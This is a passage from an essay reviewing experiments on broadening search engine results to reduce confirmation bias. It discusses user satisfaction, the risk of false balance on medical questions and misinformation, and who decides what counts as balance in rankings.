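The main objection to broader results is that people may have meant what they typed. A pregnant woman who searches for "caffeine health risks" may already know that coffee keeps people alert, and want ten pages on the risks. A search engine that gave her only five would be less useful to her.

Leung and Urminsky reply that people did not mind broader lists or answers. In each experiment that tested them, participants' ratings of usefulness and relevance did not differ significantly from those for ordinary results. The mixed-list experiment was small enough that it could have missed a moderate drop in ratings, but the two experiments on ageing would probably have detected one. As in their other studies, few participants said they had been trying to confirm a belief.

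However, the researchers had told everyone to find out about a broad subject, such as the health effects of caffeine. For someone with that task, the query "caffeine health risks" is too narrow, so a broader list suits them better. The pregnant woman types the same query, but it matches what she needs, and a search engine can't easily tell the two users apart. Participants also rated one list without seeing the alternative, so they could not know which pages they had missed.

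Leung and Urminsky accept that broader results are not always better. Their example is someone looking for the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower, who gains nothing from learning its height. A search engine would therefore have to determine which queries to broaden, as well as how to broaden them.

A button would leave that decision to the user. Leung and Urminsky asked 101 people about a "Search Broadly" button, the opposite of Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky", which goes straight to the top result, and 84 per cent were interested in using it. It is easy to express interest in a survey, though, and people who don't realise that their query is narrow have little reason to press the button. Leung and Urminsky point out that people usually stick with defaults, and that relevance ranking is itself a default that somebody chose. A button would suit the pregnant woman better, but a mixed list by default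 would better serve the person who asked too narrow a question.

### When an even split misleads

A few irrelevant links do less harm than false balance, in which an even split of results makes two sides look equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one.

The search results in Bink and colleagues' study favoured yes, although systematic reviews answered no to two of the three medical questions and yes to the third. About 40 per cent of the snippets people saw with ordinary results said only yes, and 19 per cent said only no. An even split would have been better, but it would still have made it look uncertain whether two ineffective treatments worked. Readers might also have given the yes side more attention, since across all the groups 56 per cent of first clicks went to snippets that said only yes and 1.8 per cent to snippets that said only no.

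Leung and Urminsky discuss this problem using the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Broadening the results would dilute the misinformation for someone whose query returns mostly false pages, but would show more of it to someone whose query returns accurate ones. They reply that misinformation is a problem for search whether or not an engine broadens its results. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because an engine that deliberately adds pages from the other side is responsible for adding them, and in this case they would come from less reliable sources.

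Leung and Urminsky's experiments did not measure accuracy, so they can't show how often this would happen. The broader results gave people a more positive view of older people's thinking, which is an improvement only if research on ageing supports that view. Leung and Urminsky chose caffeine for most of their work partly because it has real benefits and risks, which also makes it one of the subjects where a balanced list is least likely to mislead.

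Broader results therefore suit questions where both sides have good evidence and the person asking is willing to learn. Many everyday questions about food, money and health meet both conditions, but a search engine would have to identify them.

### Who decides what counts as balance?

In the experiments, the researchers decided how to broaden a query or classify pages by viewpoint. Leung and Urminsky wrote the broad query about caffeine. Epstein and colleagues had four people rate how far each page favoured David Cameron or Ed Miliband, then alternated pages favouring each candidate. Rieger and colleagues paid online workers to judge which side each page was on. On a real search engine, the company would make these decisions, as it already does when it chooses how to rank results.

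Each method involves choices that people could dispute. The phrase "risks and benefits" implies that a question has two sides. Alternating between candidates is simple with two but not with twelve, and a party with 2 per cent of the vote would want the same space as the government. Rieger and colleagues say they do not know what share of opposing pages is desirable, since that depends on what a person has already read. They think deciding this for users gives designers an "immense level of responsibility" and an opportunity for abuse.

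Epstein and colleagues suggest that search engines might need strict regulation if rankings influence many kinds of decisions. But a government that sets rules for balance in search results about elections has an interest in who wins, and the companies it regulates may too.

For medical questions, a search engine could use systematic reviews to make its results reflect the evidence instead of splitting them evenly between the two sides. Political and moral questions have no comparable authority, so the more defensible remedies are ones that people can see and undo, such as a notice above the results that the query covers only one side, with a link to a broader search. In their 2021 guidelines, Rieger and colleagues similarly ask designers to get users' consent, explain each intervention and let people switch it off. Nobody has yet tested whether such a link would change what people believe,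 or whether the people who most need it would click on it.
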